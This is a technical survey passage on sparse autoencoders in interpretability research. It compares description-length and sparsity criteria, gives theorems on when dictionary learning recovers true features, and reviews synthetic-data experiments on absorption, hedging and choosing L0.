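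Ayonrinde and colleagues analyze a small case with two on-or-off features. Let A be "legal text" and B "mentions a judge", each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary without splitting has one latent for A and one for B, and both are active when both features are present. A dictionary with splitting has three latents, "A without B", "B without A" and "both", and at most one is active on any token. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but splitting always gives a lower L0.

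Either set of latents can have the shorter description length, depending on how often A and B occur together. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens. The two latents then take 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits per token and the three take 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954, so splitting makes the description longer. If A and B occur together on 9% of tokens, the two latents still take 0.938 bits, but the three take only 2 × H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598. The description lengths are equal when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, which is a quarter of the tokens on which each occurs.

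| Features | Latents | L0 | Bits, latents coded separately | Bits, latents coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Independent | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Together on 9% of tokens | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.595 |
| Together on 9% of tokens | A only, B only, both | 0.11 | 0.598 | 0.595 |

The last column shows the description length if the sender may use a single code for the whole set of latents. There are four possible situations (neither feature, A only, B only, both), and the receiver can identify which one has occurred from the latents of either dictionary. An ideal joint code therefore gives both dictionaries the same description length. The preference in this example comes entirely from the rule that each latent has its own code, which Ayonrinde and colleagues adopted to keep the latents understandable.

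The difference between the separate and joint code lengths is a standard measure of statistical dependence called total correlation. It is zero when the latents are independent and grows as they become more predictable from one another. Among dictionaries that convey the same information, the rule therefore selects the one whose latents are closest to independent, because it has the shortest separate code. This is a good way to find the natural features of the data if those features vary independently. But features such as "legal text" and "mentions a judge" don't, and the rule then favors latents for their combinations.

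It again makes little difference whether the description length includes the dictionary, since in the correlated case the extra direction saves as many bits as it adds after about 16,000 tokens. If the dictionary has a fixed width, the extra latent also takes a place that could go to a feature the dictionary doesn't yet represent, which makes splitting less favorable.

The rule does discourage what *DECODE* (2026) calls "incoherent splitting", in which the boundary between two latents is arbitrary. *DECODE* warns that tests of one latent at a time miss this problem because each latent looks fine alone. Suppose a latent active on 10% of tokens splits into two halves, such as "legal text on odd-numbered pages" and "legal text on even-numbered pages". L0 stays at 0.1, but the description length rises from H(0.1) = 0.469 bits to 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits. Description length correctly favors the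 single latent here. However, splitting "legal text" into contracts and court rulings would add exactly as many bits, unless the new latents also improved the reconstruction.

Narrow dictionaries have a related problem. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, consider three features with perpendicular directions and an SAE with only two latents. The SAE can represent the second and third features and drop the first, or use one latent for the sum of the first two and the other for the third. When both latents may be active at once, the dictionary that combines the first two features has the lower error exactly when the second feature occurs more often with the first than without it. They measure description length by L0 and leave out the dictionary's length, but including it wouldn't change this result, because both dictionaries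 contain two directions. They conclude that polysemantic latents can be the best response to the training data rather than a failure of training.

### Animals and birds

Hierarchical features show even more clearly how much the coding rule matters. Every bird is an animal, so a latent for "bird" is never active without one for "animal". Suppose 10% of tokens are about animals and half of those are about birds. A conventional SAE tends to use two latents that are never active together, "bird" and "animal other than a bird", because this keeps L0 at 0.1, while using "animal" and "bird" would raise it to 0.15.

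With separate codes, the conventional dictionary takes 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits per token, while "animal" and "bird" take H(0.1) + H(0.05) = 0.755. But Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow trees, in which the sender first transmits whether "animal" is active and, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird. Coded this way, the same two latents take H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5) = 0.569 bits, slightly fewer than the conventional dictionary.

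An ideal joint code would again remove the difference. It would use 0.569 bits with either dictionary to encode the three possible situations (no animal, a bird, another animal). The tree already reaches this minimum. Its code is 0.004 bits shorter than the conventional dictionary's only because the conventional latents, unlike the tree's, have to be coded separately.

The shorter code also does not guarantee that the parent is a natural category. Suppose the data has a third kind of token, Korean text, that is as common as tokens about birds and as tokens about other animals, and no token belongs to two kinds. One tree has the parent "animal" with the child "bird", plus a separate latent for Korean text. Another has the unnatural parent "bird or Korean text" with the child "Korean text", plus a separate latent for other animals. Both trees need three directions, can reconstruct the activations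 exactly, and cost 0.855 bits per token. Only further structure in the data could favor "animal", such as tokens about animals in general that activate the parent alone.

Real language models may well contain such structure. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE with parent and child latents for language models. It showed less absorption than a standard SAE. Absorption is a fault in which a latent seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, which activate a different latent instead. In one example, a token from the name of the Smurfs' creator activated a parent latent for words that sound like "pay", a child latent for the spelling "Pey", and a latent for comic books. None of the standard SAE's 32 most active latents captured the comic-book context. This is evidence that trees can produce features more natural to humans,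 but it doesn't show that a shorter description was the reason.

### Two codes for the same activation

Even after training has fixed the dictionary, one activation can have several equally sparse codes. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − αf₁, where α is a positive number. Then

f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

The code on the left uses f₁ and f₂, and the one on the right uses f₁ and f₃. Both have two active latents and no error, so neither L0 nor reconstruction error distinguishes them. If f₂ is labeled "legal text" and f₃ is labeled "being unable to do something", the same activation has two different explanations. The L1 penalty would favor the code on the left because its strengths are smaller, but it is not obvious why the sum of strengths should determine what an activation means.

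Description length can break the tie if the frequency of each strength is already fixed, because common strengths get shorter codewords than rare ones. If f₁ usually has strength 1 and seldom has strength 1 + α, the code on the left is shorter. But these frequencies depend on which codes the encoder has been choosing. Suppose the activation f₁ + f₂ occurs on 10% of tokens and every other activation is zero. An encoder that always chooses the left-hand code uses f₁ and f₂ on 10% of tokens each and needs 0.938 bits per token. An encoder that always chooses the right-hand code uses f₁ and f₃ just as often, each always at the same strength, so it also needs 0.938 bits per token and the two codes remain tied.

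Now suppose f₁ also occurs alone, at strength 1, on another 10% of tokens. With the left-hand code, f₁ always has the same strength, and the total is 1.191 bits. With the right-hand code, f₁ has strength 1 half the time and 1 + α the other half, and the total is 1.391 bits. The tie-break now correctly selects the left-hand code, because the data include f₁ without f₂. But if f₁ had strength 1 + α when it occurred alone, the right-hand code would be shorter by the same 0.2 bits. And if α is smaller than the rounding step for strengths, 1 and 1 + α round to the same number, so the two codes tie again.

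The tie-break therefore works when the data contain the features in different combinations and the strengths still differ after rounding. Even then, it selects the code that best matches the latents' frequencies, which may not be the code that the network's later layers use.

### Applications since the first proposal

The most complete later application is to an image model. Fel and colleagues question the assumption that each feature is a single direction. The orientation of a curve, for example, varies around a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. An ordinary SAE splits it among many latents, each covering a narrow range of orientations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that this splitting is unavoidable when the error has to be low and a feature has more dimensions than the SAE may use at once.

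Fel and colleagues instead group directions into blocks that switch on and off together. Their description length has four parts: which blocks are active, the numbers inside those blocks, the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose cost they spread over all the activations it serves. This addresses both the missing dictionary charge and the lossy comparison in the GPT-2 example. With N activations of d numbers and G blocks of b directions, the dictionary costs

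½ × G × b × (d − b) × log₂(N) / N

bits per activation. For d = 768 and a billion activations, this is about 1 bit for 32,768 blocks of three directions. For a lookup table with one direction per activation, it is more than 11,000 bits.

Blocks save bits because one label covers several directions. Choosing 8 blocks out of 4,096 takes 81 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 24 directions individually out of 12,288 would take 247 bits. As with trees, the code is shorter because its designers chose in advance what kind of structure it can use.

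In one version of the method, where the directions within a block are perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description. When Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 directions per block, the average block used only about three. They also found that a single block detected object categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, better than a single SAE latent did. In this case, the shorter description came with features more natural to humans.

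The best block size is less certain. In another version it ranged from one to three, and a block of one is an ordinary SAE latent. Fel and colleagues note that the differences near the minimum were small, and they trust only the general trend. Their main comparison also holds the number of blocks constant, so the block dictionaries contain more directions than the SAEs they outperform. The description length includes the bits needed to encode the extra directions, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping them.

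Description length has so far been only partly applied to language models. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen 3.5 whose latents respond to curved regions of activation space instead of single directions. They argue that minimum description length needs a class of models whose own length is well defined without reference to the data, and they suggest polynomials, but they train with a measure of sparsity rather than a count of bits. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also describes SAE training as compression, but uses the sum of the latents' strengths as the measure of message length. No one seems to have published a full run of the MDL-SAE procedure on a language model with the dictionary's length included in the total.

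Researchers also disagree about what should count as a simple explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that how to measure simplicity is an open question for interpretability. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), an explanation's complexity depends partly on the goals and prior knowledge of the person interpreting it. If so, we can't tell from the number of bits in an SAE's code how simple its explanation is for a human reader.

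Mencattini and colleagues came closest to testing this on language models. They compared published SAEs for Google's Gemma in pairs where one SAE was at least as good as the other on both L0 and error, and better on at least one. By their theory, the SAE that is better on these measures should tend to have more mixed latents. But among SAEs trained with TopK, that SAE had the higher auto-interpretability score in 89% of pairs. They take this as a sign that the score is a poor measure of polysemanticity.

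The same result could instead mean that more compressed codes are easier to explain. The theorem is about the best possible SAE under each set of limits, and some trained SAEs fall short of it. An SAE with lower L0 and lower error may have a wider dictionary or better training, which could also make its latents clearer. L0 doesn't include the dictionary's width, so these comparisons can't show whether the advantage would remain if all the bits were counted.

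## When sparse coding provably recovers the true features

Correlated features can make the sparsest description the wrong one, as in the example where green never occurs without black. But mathematicians have also proved that under certain conditions the sparsest description must be the right one. Their theorems assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one fixed dictionary. Those directions are the "true features", and the question is whether someone who sees only the activations can find them.

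### How sparsity reveals directions

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and two features with perpendicular directions vary independently along the same bell curve. A plot of many activations is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged, so no amount of data can show which pair of perpendicular axes the features lie on. If each feature is instead absent most of the time, nearly all the non-zero points lie on two lines through the origin, which run along the features' directions.

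Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can separate the factors behind a set of observations without some prior assumption about them. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) starts from this theorem, and the round cloud is a simple case of it. Dictionary learning assumes sparsity, so even its most favorable theorems apply only to a restricted search.

### Coherence and the uniqueness condition

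Features are harder to tell apart when their directions overlap. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions, ignoring signs:

μ = max |⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩| for i ≠ j

All directions have length one, so μ is 0 if they are all perpendicular and 1 if two of them lie on the same line. A theorem that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits to Donoho, Elad and colleagues guarantees that an activation has at most one code with k or fewer active features, provided that

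k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

or equivalently, as *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) puts it, μ < 1/(2k − 1).

The proof is by contradiction. If an activation had two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Let c be the size of the largest coefficient in this combination, and take the dot product of the combination with that coefficient's direction. The direction itself contributes c, and each of the other 2k − 1 contributes at most μc. They can cancel c only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1, which the condition rules out.

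In the three-spoke example, μ is ½, so the guarantee covers one active feature but not two. Since w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, two active features can produce the same activation as a single feature with a negative strength. An SAE avoids this ambiguity because its strengths cannot be negative, a restriction the theorem does not use.

Coherence cannot be arbitrarily low when there are more directions than dimensions. For m directions in d dimensions, the Welch bound is

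μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

*The Sparsity Gap* (2010) puts μ at roughly 1/√d or more once there are at least twice as many directions as dimensions. Valentin and colleagues point out that the number of active features the theorem can cover therefore grows only with √d.

The SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions, so its coherence is at least 0.0355. The condition becomes k < 14.6, which guarantees recovery for at most 14 active features, but the SAE uses 65 on average. Covering 65 would require a coherence below 1/129, which is impossible for 25,000 directions in fewer than about 10,000 dimensions. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the limit for a very large dictionary is 24 active features.

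These figures are for directions spread out as evenly as possible. If the 25,000 directions were random, the largest overlap among their 312 million pairs would be about 0.21, and the guarantee would cover only two active features.

### Why typical cases are better

An activation that fails the condition may still have only one sparse code. The proof assumes that every pair of directions overlaps as much as the worst pair, and that all the interference has the same sign. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.036, with either sign equally likely. If 65 features are active at strength 1, each feature's readout is changed by interference from the other 64. The total change would be about 2.3 if all the interference had the same sign, but it is typically about 0.29 when the signs are random.

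Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" for this reason. They recommend the restricted isometry property, which depends on how whole groups of directions behave together. Another option is the spark, the smallest number of directions that can combine to give zero. The proof above then needs only 2k to be less than the spark. Any 768 random directions in 768 dimensions are almost certain to be independent, so the spark is 769 and every code with up to 384 active features is unique. A code with 65 active features is well within this limit. But this uniqueness requires exact reconstruction, and the GPT-2 SAE leaves 7% of the variance unexplained. When that much error is allowed, one weak feature can often replace another with little increase in error.

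Even when a code is unique, an SAE may be unable to find it. The SAE's encoder makes a single pass, taking dot products and keeping the large ones. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) shows that one pass is enough if the dictionary is sufficiently incoherent. When all active features have strength 1, the classical condition is enough, because every active feature then has a dot product of at least 1 − (k − 1)μ and every inactive one at most kμ. Unequal strengths make the task harder, and if one feature is ten times as strong as another, the guarantee for a dictionary of GPT-2's size no longer covers even two active features.

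Typical-case reasoning helps less here. With 25,000 random directions and 65 features active at strength 1, most inactive features have readouts near zero, but there are so many that about seven should exceed 1. An encoder that kept the 65 largest readouts would pick about 41 active features and 24 inactive ones. A slower search could do better, but Bricken and colleagues worried that it would find features that the network itself cannot extract.

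Real features are not random, and networks may reduce the overlap between features that often occur together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares the overlap across whole dictionaries with the overlap among latents that are active at the same time. Standard SAEs had fairly incoherent dictionaries but often activated overlapping latents together. The paper's design, MP-SAE, chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Its dictionary was more coherent overall, but the latents it used together overlapped less. The coherence of the whole dictionary therefore poorly predicts how much interference a particular code contains.

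### Finding the dictionary as well

The uniqueness theorem only covers codes within one known dictionary, so it cannot rule out a wrong dictionary like the one in the black-and-green example. Even if the true directions there were perpendicular, with a coherence of 0, the dictionary {a, a + b} would still give a sparser description. Ruling out such dictionaries also requires the features to occur in enough different combinations.

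Theorems about finding the dictionary and the codes together are correspondingly harder to prove. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) counts only three earlier papers that proved such theorems for noiseless data without assuming a probability distribution for the strengths. With such an assumption, roughly r log r samples are enough to recover r directions if the number of active features is at most on the order of √r. But that result applies only to dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, so it does not cover superposition.

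Noise increases the amount of data needed. Valentin and colleagues use a result by Jung and colleagues, in which the minimum number of samples grows with the square of the dictionary's size, so doubling the dictionary quadruples the minimum. The minimum shrinks as the signal becomes stronger relative to the noise. Going from 25,000 latents to the 16 million that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4 would multiply it by about 410,000. The result assumes normally distributed strengths and noise, so it is only a rough guide for language models. Still, a researcher cannot keep widening a dictionary on a fixed dataset and expect every new direction to be a true one.

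Valentin and colleagues also tested whether the way SAEs learn limits their results. They adapted KSVD, an older algorithm that alternates between finding codes for the current dictionary and adjusting each direction to fit the activations that use it. Their changes cut the running time from an estimated 30 days to 8 minutes, according to the Stanford AI Lab. The resulting dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M did about as well as SAEs on six standard measures, and they conclude that SAEs find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem. The match is weaker evidence that those solutions are the true features, because both methods optimize for a sparse code with a small error and would share any bias in that goal. Before it was modified, KSVD also tended to produce highly coherent dictionaries, so low error alone does not lead to the incoherent dictionaries that the theorems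 require.

### Perfect reconstruction without the true features

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study SAEs and related methods under very favorable assumptions. Activations are sums of fixed directions with non-negative strengths, and each of the n features is absent with probability at least S. They also assume that 1 − S ≤ 1/n, so an activation contains at most one feature on average. They show that even then, an SAE with more latents than features can reconstruct the activations perfectly without recovering any of the features.

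A small example shows how. Let the true features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), never active together, and give the SAE three latents with these directions:

u = (1, 1)/√2, v = (1, −1)/√2, v′ = (−1, 1)/√2

A ReLU encoder with the same directions activates u and v at strength 1/√2 for (1, 0), and their weighted sum is exactly (1, 0). It activates u and v′ for (0, 1), and their weighted sum is exactly (0, 1). The error is always zero, but every latent is at least 45 degrees from every true feature.

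The false code uses two latents where the true one uses one. An L1 penalty would rule it out, since its strengths sum to √2 instead of 1. TopK with k = 1 would also rule it out, because one latent would have to reproduce each feature. But with k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly. In Tang and colleagues' general theory, the loss is only the reconstruction error, and the activation function enforces sparsity. Their result is therefore most worrying for SAEs that can use more latents than an activation has features, and researchers choose k without knowing how many features there are.

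Training can also get stuck at a suboptimal solution. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, two perpendicular features share one latent, whose decoder direction is the average of the two. A second latent is never active, so it receives no training signal and stays dead. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot reduce the error, though giving each feature its own latent would bring it to zero. This helps explain why researchers often restart dead latents with new directions.

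Their theorem on absorption is similar. It proves that when features form a hierarchy, training has possible stopping points at which one latent covers some of a concept's subtypes and another covers the rest, but it doesn't establish how often training ends at one. The main theory has no comparable theorem for feature splitting, although the condition for zero error allows duplicates, since two latents can each supply half of the same feature.

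It is unclear how much of this carries over to real SAEs. Tang and colleagues replace the full loss with a sum of separate errors for each feature, and the approximation may be off by as much as

n²C(1 − S)²

where C is the largest squared error on any activation. If an activation contains one feature on average, this limit is C itself, which is no help. At a tenth of a feature on average, it falls to 0.01C. The 65 active latents of the GPT-2 SAE are far outside this range, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that moderate sparsity remains an open question.

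Feature anchoring, a proposed remedy, ties some of the SAE's directions to directions the researcher already knows. It improved recovery on both synthetic data and real activations. But the improvement comes from outside information, because the researcher has to decide beforehand what some of the features are.

### Each encoder assumes a geometry

So far the features have been directions whose contributions add up. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examine what SAEs do when concepts have other shapes. They show that an SAE's encoder usually amounts to a linear map followed by a move to the nearest point in a fixed set. For ReLU the set contains all lists of non-negative numbers, and for TopK it contains those with at most k non-zero entries. The choice of set limits the regions of activation space in which a latent can be active, and therefore the concepts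 it can isolate.

| Encoder | Where a latent can be active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU (ReLU with a threshold) | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from all the others |
| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions around the origin | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a stored example point | Distance separates the concepts |

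A concept can violate the ReLU assumption even if it lies along a single direction. Suppose three concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, at 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent that is active at 2 must also be active at 1 or 3, so no latent can isolate the middle concept.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every instance of a concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a concept that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 for one that no line could separate. For comparison, a latent that responds to three equally common concepts would score 0.5.

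A second experiment used five concepts in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK reconstructed a concept well (less than 20% of its variance missing) only when k was larger than the concept's intrinsic dimension. A small k therefore failed on the large concepts, and a large k used more latents than the small ones needed. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents to the concept.

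Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle both problems by measuring distances to stored points and letting the number of active latents vary. It scored 1 on both concepts in the first experiment, and had the most specific latents for parts of speech in a small language model and for object classes in the image model DINOv2. These tests favor SpaDE somewhat, because the concepts were mutually exclusive, as clusters are. Most features of a text can occur together, as when a passage is in Korean and about law.

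Hierarchies are another geometry that standard SAEs handle badly. *From Flat to Hierarchical* considers concepts where a parent's direction is perpendicular to its children's, while siblings' directions may overlap. MP-SAE recovered this arrangement in synthetic data when the overlap was low or moderate, and the standard SAEs did not. The paper does not present MP-SAE as better in general, since MP-SAE's assumptions may be a poor fit for concepts without a hierarchy.

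Hindupur and colleagues conclude that researchers should design the SAE to match the geometry of the concepts. But researchers mostly use SAEs because they do not yet know what the concepts are. If two designs return different features from the same activations, comparing their sparsity and error will not show which design matches the concepts' actual geometry.

### Sparse, incoherent and linear in place of natural

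The theorems answer part of Goodman's problem by showing that compression selects the true features under the right conditions. "Green" and "grue" are interchangeable because each can be defined just as simply in terms of the other, but sparse features break this symmetry. In the plot with two lines of points, the true axes describe most points with one active feature, while rotated axes need two.

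Those conditions serve a purpose much like that of Lewis's perfectly natural properties, although none of these researchers draws the parallel. Lewis excludes unnatural vocabularies before comparing lengths, and the theorems similarly exclude worlds in which many features are active at once, overlap heavily or combine in ways other than addition. Both restrictions need independent justification.

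The true features in these theorems also need not be natural to humans. Tang and colleagues observe that researchers typically assume each true feature is a concept people can interpret, but the proofs don't depend on this. If a network uses the feature "Korean text or an HTTP request", as the one-neuron network described earlier does, a dictionary that returns it describes the activations correctly.

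Evidence for the restriction is mixed. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites many studies that found directions for particular concepts, from facial characteristics to the refusal of unsafe requests. It also cites exceptions, including days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, and features that depend on the size of an activation as well as its direction. Checking the learned dictionary doesn't settle the matter, because a dictionary can be incoherent and still be wrong. For example, any two perpendicular axes through the round cloud have a coherence of 0, but only one pair is correct.

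## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data lets researchers check a learned dictionary against the true features, which are unknown in a real network. They choose the feature directions, add them together to make activations, train a dictionary on the activations alone, and compare the result with the original directions.

### The simplest factorization

An early experiment of this kind appears in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal notes from its interpretability team. The team had no satisfactory definition of a feature and no good way to choose the size of a dictionary. It suggested that defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations" might solve both problems.

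A factorization writes the matrix of activations as A = SD, where D contains the dictionary's directions and S contains their strengths in each activation. The team measured simplicity as the total information in S and D. To estimate it, they sorted the entries of each matrix into 100 bins and summed −log₂(p) over all entries, where p is the fraction of that matrix's entries in the same bin. This total includes the information in the dictionary, which the later formula for MDL-SAEs leaves out.

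They then randomly projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions and tried to recover the original factors with dictionaries of many sizes. On a plot of error against total information, the solutions "bounced" when the dictionary had as many entries as true factors. Solutions of that size gave the best available trade-offs between error and information, and their directions also matched the planted ones best. A smaller dictionary has to combine factors, which adds error or makes the code denser, while a larger one adds directions that must be described but represent nothing new.

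Anthropic's researchers thought that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". They later studied small networks that classify handwritten digits, looking for a similar sign, an "elbow" in the reconstruction error, and did not find one. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a low error required either many active latents or almost as many latents as there were images, which is close to a lookup table. The team's work on language models had also produced interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the true ones. No one seems to have published a report since then of a bounce in total information for a language model's activations.

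### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

They compared TopK and JumpReLU with two newer designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch, so it keeps an average of 20 per activation, whereas TopK keeps exactly 20 for every activation. A Matryoshka SAE consists of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself.

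When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

The 67% figure is weak evidence because random directions could explain more. For any activation, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and so explains about 12% of its squared length. If each of 20 latents explained the same share of what was left, together they would explain more than 90% without matching any true feature.

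Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter constraint, which leaves training less room to find alternative codes. But the data didn't satisfy that constraint. The number of planted features in an activation varied around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and only 9% of activations contained exactly 20. BatchTopK could have matched this variation but still failed. An added restriction can therefore determine whether training finds the true features, but here it seems to have helped by steering the training, not by describing the features more accurately. This makes it hard to predict which restriction will help.

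The advantage was also fragile. In a second version of the test, feature frequencies had a long tail: the most common feature was active in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in one in 316,000. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, while the other designs recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which reduce the loss most. By my calculation, the most frequent 9% account for about 59% of all feature activity, so a rare feature has very little effect on the average error.

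TopK did not stand out on a real language model, where SAEs with parts frozen at random values scored about as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on synthetic data was "an artifact of that simplified setup".

### Absorption

The features in that test were independent of one another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied dependent features. They planted four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was active 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

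The researchers then made one change, allowing feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 was also present. The latent for feature 0 now stayed off whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 took the direction f₀ + f₁ instead of f₁. The reconstruction was still exact, but the average number of active latents for the pair fell from 0.30 to 0.25. This is the absorption mentioned earlier, and the sparsity penalty causes it.

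Counting bits instead of active latents wouldn't have prevented it. As with animals and birds, the true features have the shorter description only if the code already allows for a hierarchy.

Chanin and colleagues call the resulting latents "gerrymandered". In one example from Gemma-2-2B, a latent was active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", which had its own latent. Removing the "short" latent's contribution sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. So the model used "starts with S" for this word, even though the first latent represented "starts with S, except for 'short'". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

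### Hedging

Absorption happens when the dictionary has room for both features. If it has room for only one, the SAE may mix them, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. The paper's simplest case has two perpendicular features and a single latent. Feature 1 is active 25% of the time, and feature 2 is active in a fifth of those cases and never without feature 1.

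The ideal latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Leaving aside the SAE's constant offsets, its expected squared error would be 0.05, because it misses feature 2 on 5% of activations. But a latent whose feature 2 component is about a quarter the size of its feature 1 component has an error of 0.038. The trained SAE had almost exactly this mixture. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because adding some of feature 2 doesn't make the latent active more often.

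Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy between features. When two features occurred together more often than chance, the latent for one mixed in some of the other if the L1 penalty was weak, but a strong penalty could prevent this. When they occurred together less often than chance, the latent for one contained a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty made no difference. In both cases, an SAE with a latent for each feature recovered the two features correctly.

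| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A general latent stays off where a specific one is active | A latent contains part of a correlated feature |
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |
| Features involved | Parent and child | Any correlated pair |

For features in a hierarchy, changing the dictionary's size therefore replaces hedging with absorption, or the reverse. To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along those of the new latents. The shift was largest in narrow dictionaries, but even in the widest they tried, with 65,536 latents, it was larger than chance would produce. Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries make them more prone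 to hedging.

### The wrong number of active latents

Mixing also occurs when the dictionary is wide enough but too few latents are allowed to be active. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions. On average, 11 features were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. One with an L0 of 18 still found many of them, but in one with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

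The researchers built an SAE from the true features and limited it to five active latents. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, so the result at an L0 of 5 wasn't a failure of training. When there are fewer active latents than active features, a latent reconstructs more of the activation if it also includes part of the features that usually occur with its own. The researchers also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there.

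This is a serious problem for the standard way of comparing SAEs, which favors the one with the lower error at the same L0, because a researcher using it would reject an SAE that had the true features.

Description length as Ayonrinde and colleagues use it can't easily correct the choice of L0 either, because their method compares only SAEs with nearly equal error, and SAEs of the same width have different errors when their L0 differs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions as a guide instead. Latents that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, and in the synthetic data this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

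The results were less clear-cut in language models. For SAEs with 32,768 latents, the average similarity had a clear minimum in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B but a long, shallow one in Gemma-2-2B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and simple classifiers that used only a few latents worked best near that point. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, which suggests that they are too sparse.

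This is the closest result in a language model to Anthropic's bounce, but the minimum is over L0, not over dictionary size or total information. It is also weaker evidence for true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the measure is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one, and a dictionary with little overlap can still be wrong.

### A larger benchmark

Most of these experiments are tiny and add one complication at a time. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined the complications in a set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features overlap, vary in frequency and are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies. About 34 features are active at once. The researchers gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect that real SAEs also have fewer latents than a language model has features.

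The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88 when each latent served as a detector for the feature it matched most closely. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a single linear boundary per feature was enough to read most of the information from the activations.

MP-SAE, which chooses latents one at a time, reconstructed the data best, but its latents matched the planted features poorly. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, which increased their overlap, MP-SAE's reconstruction improved while its match to the features got worse. MP-SAE was using accidental overlaps between directions to lower the error. This supports Bricken and colleagues' preference for plain encoders, because a more powerful search can find a better code that corresponds less closely to the features.

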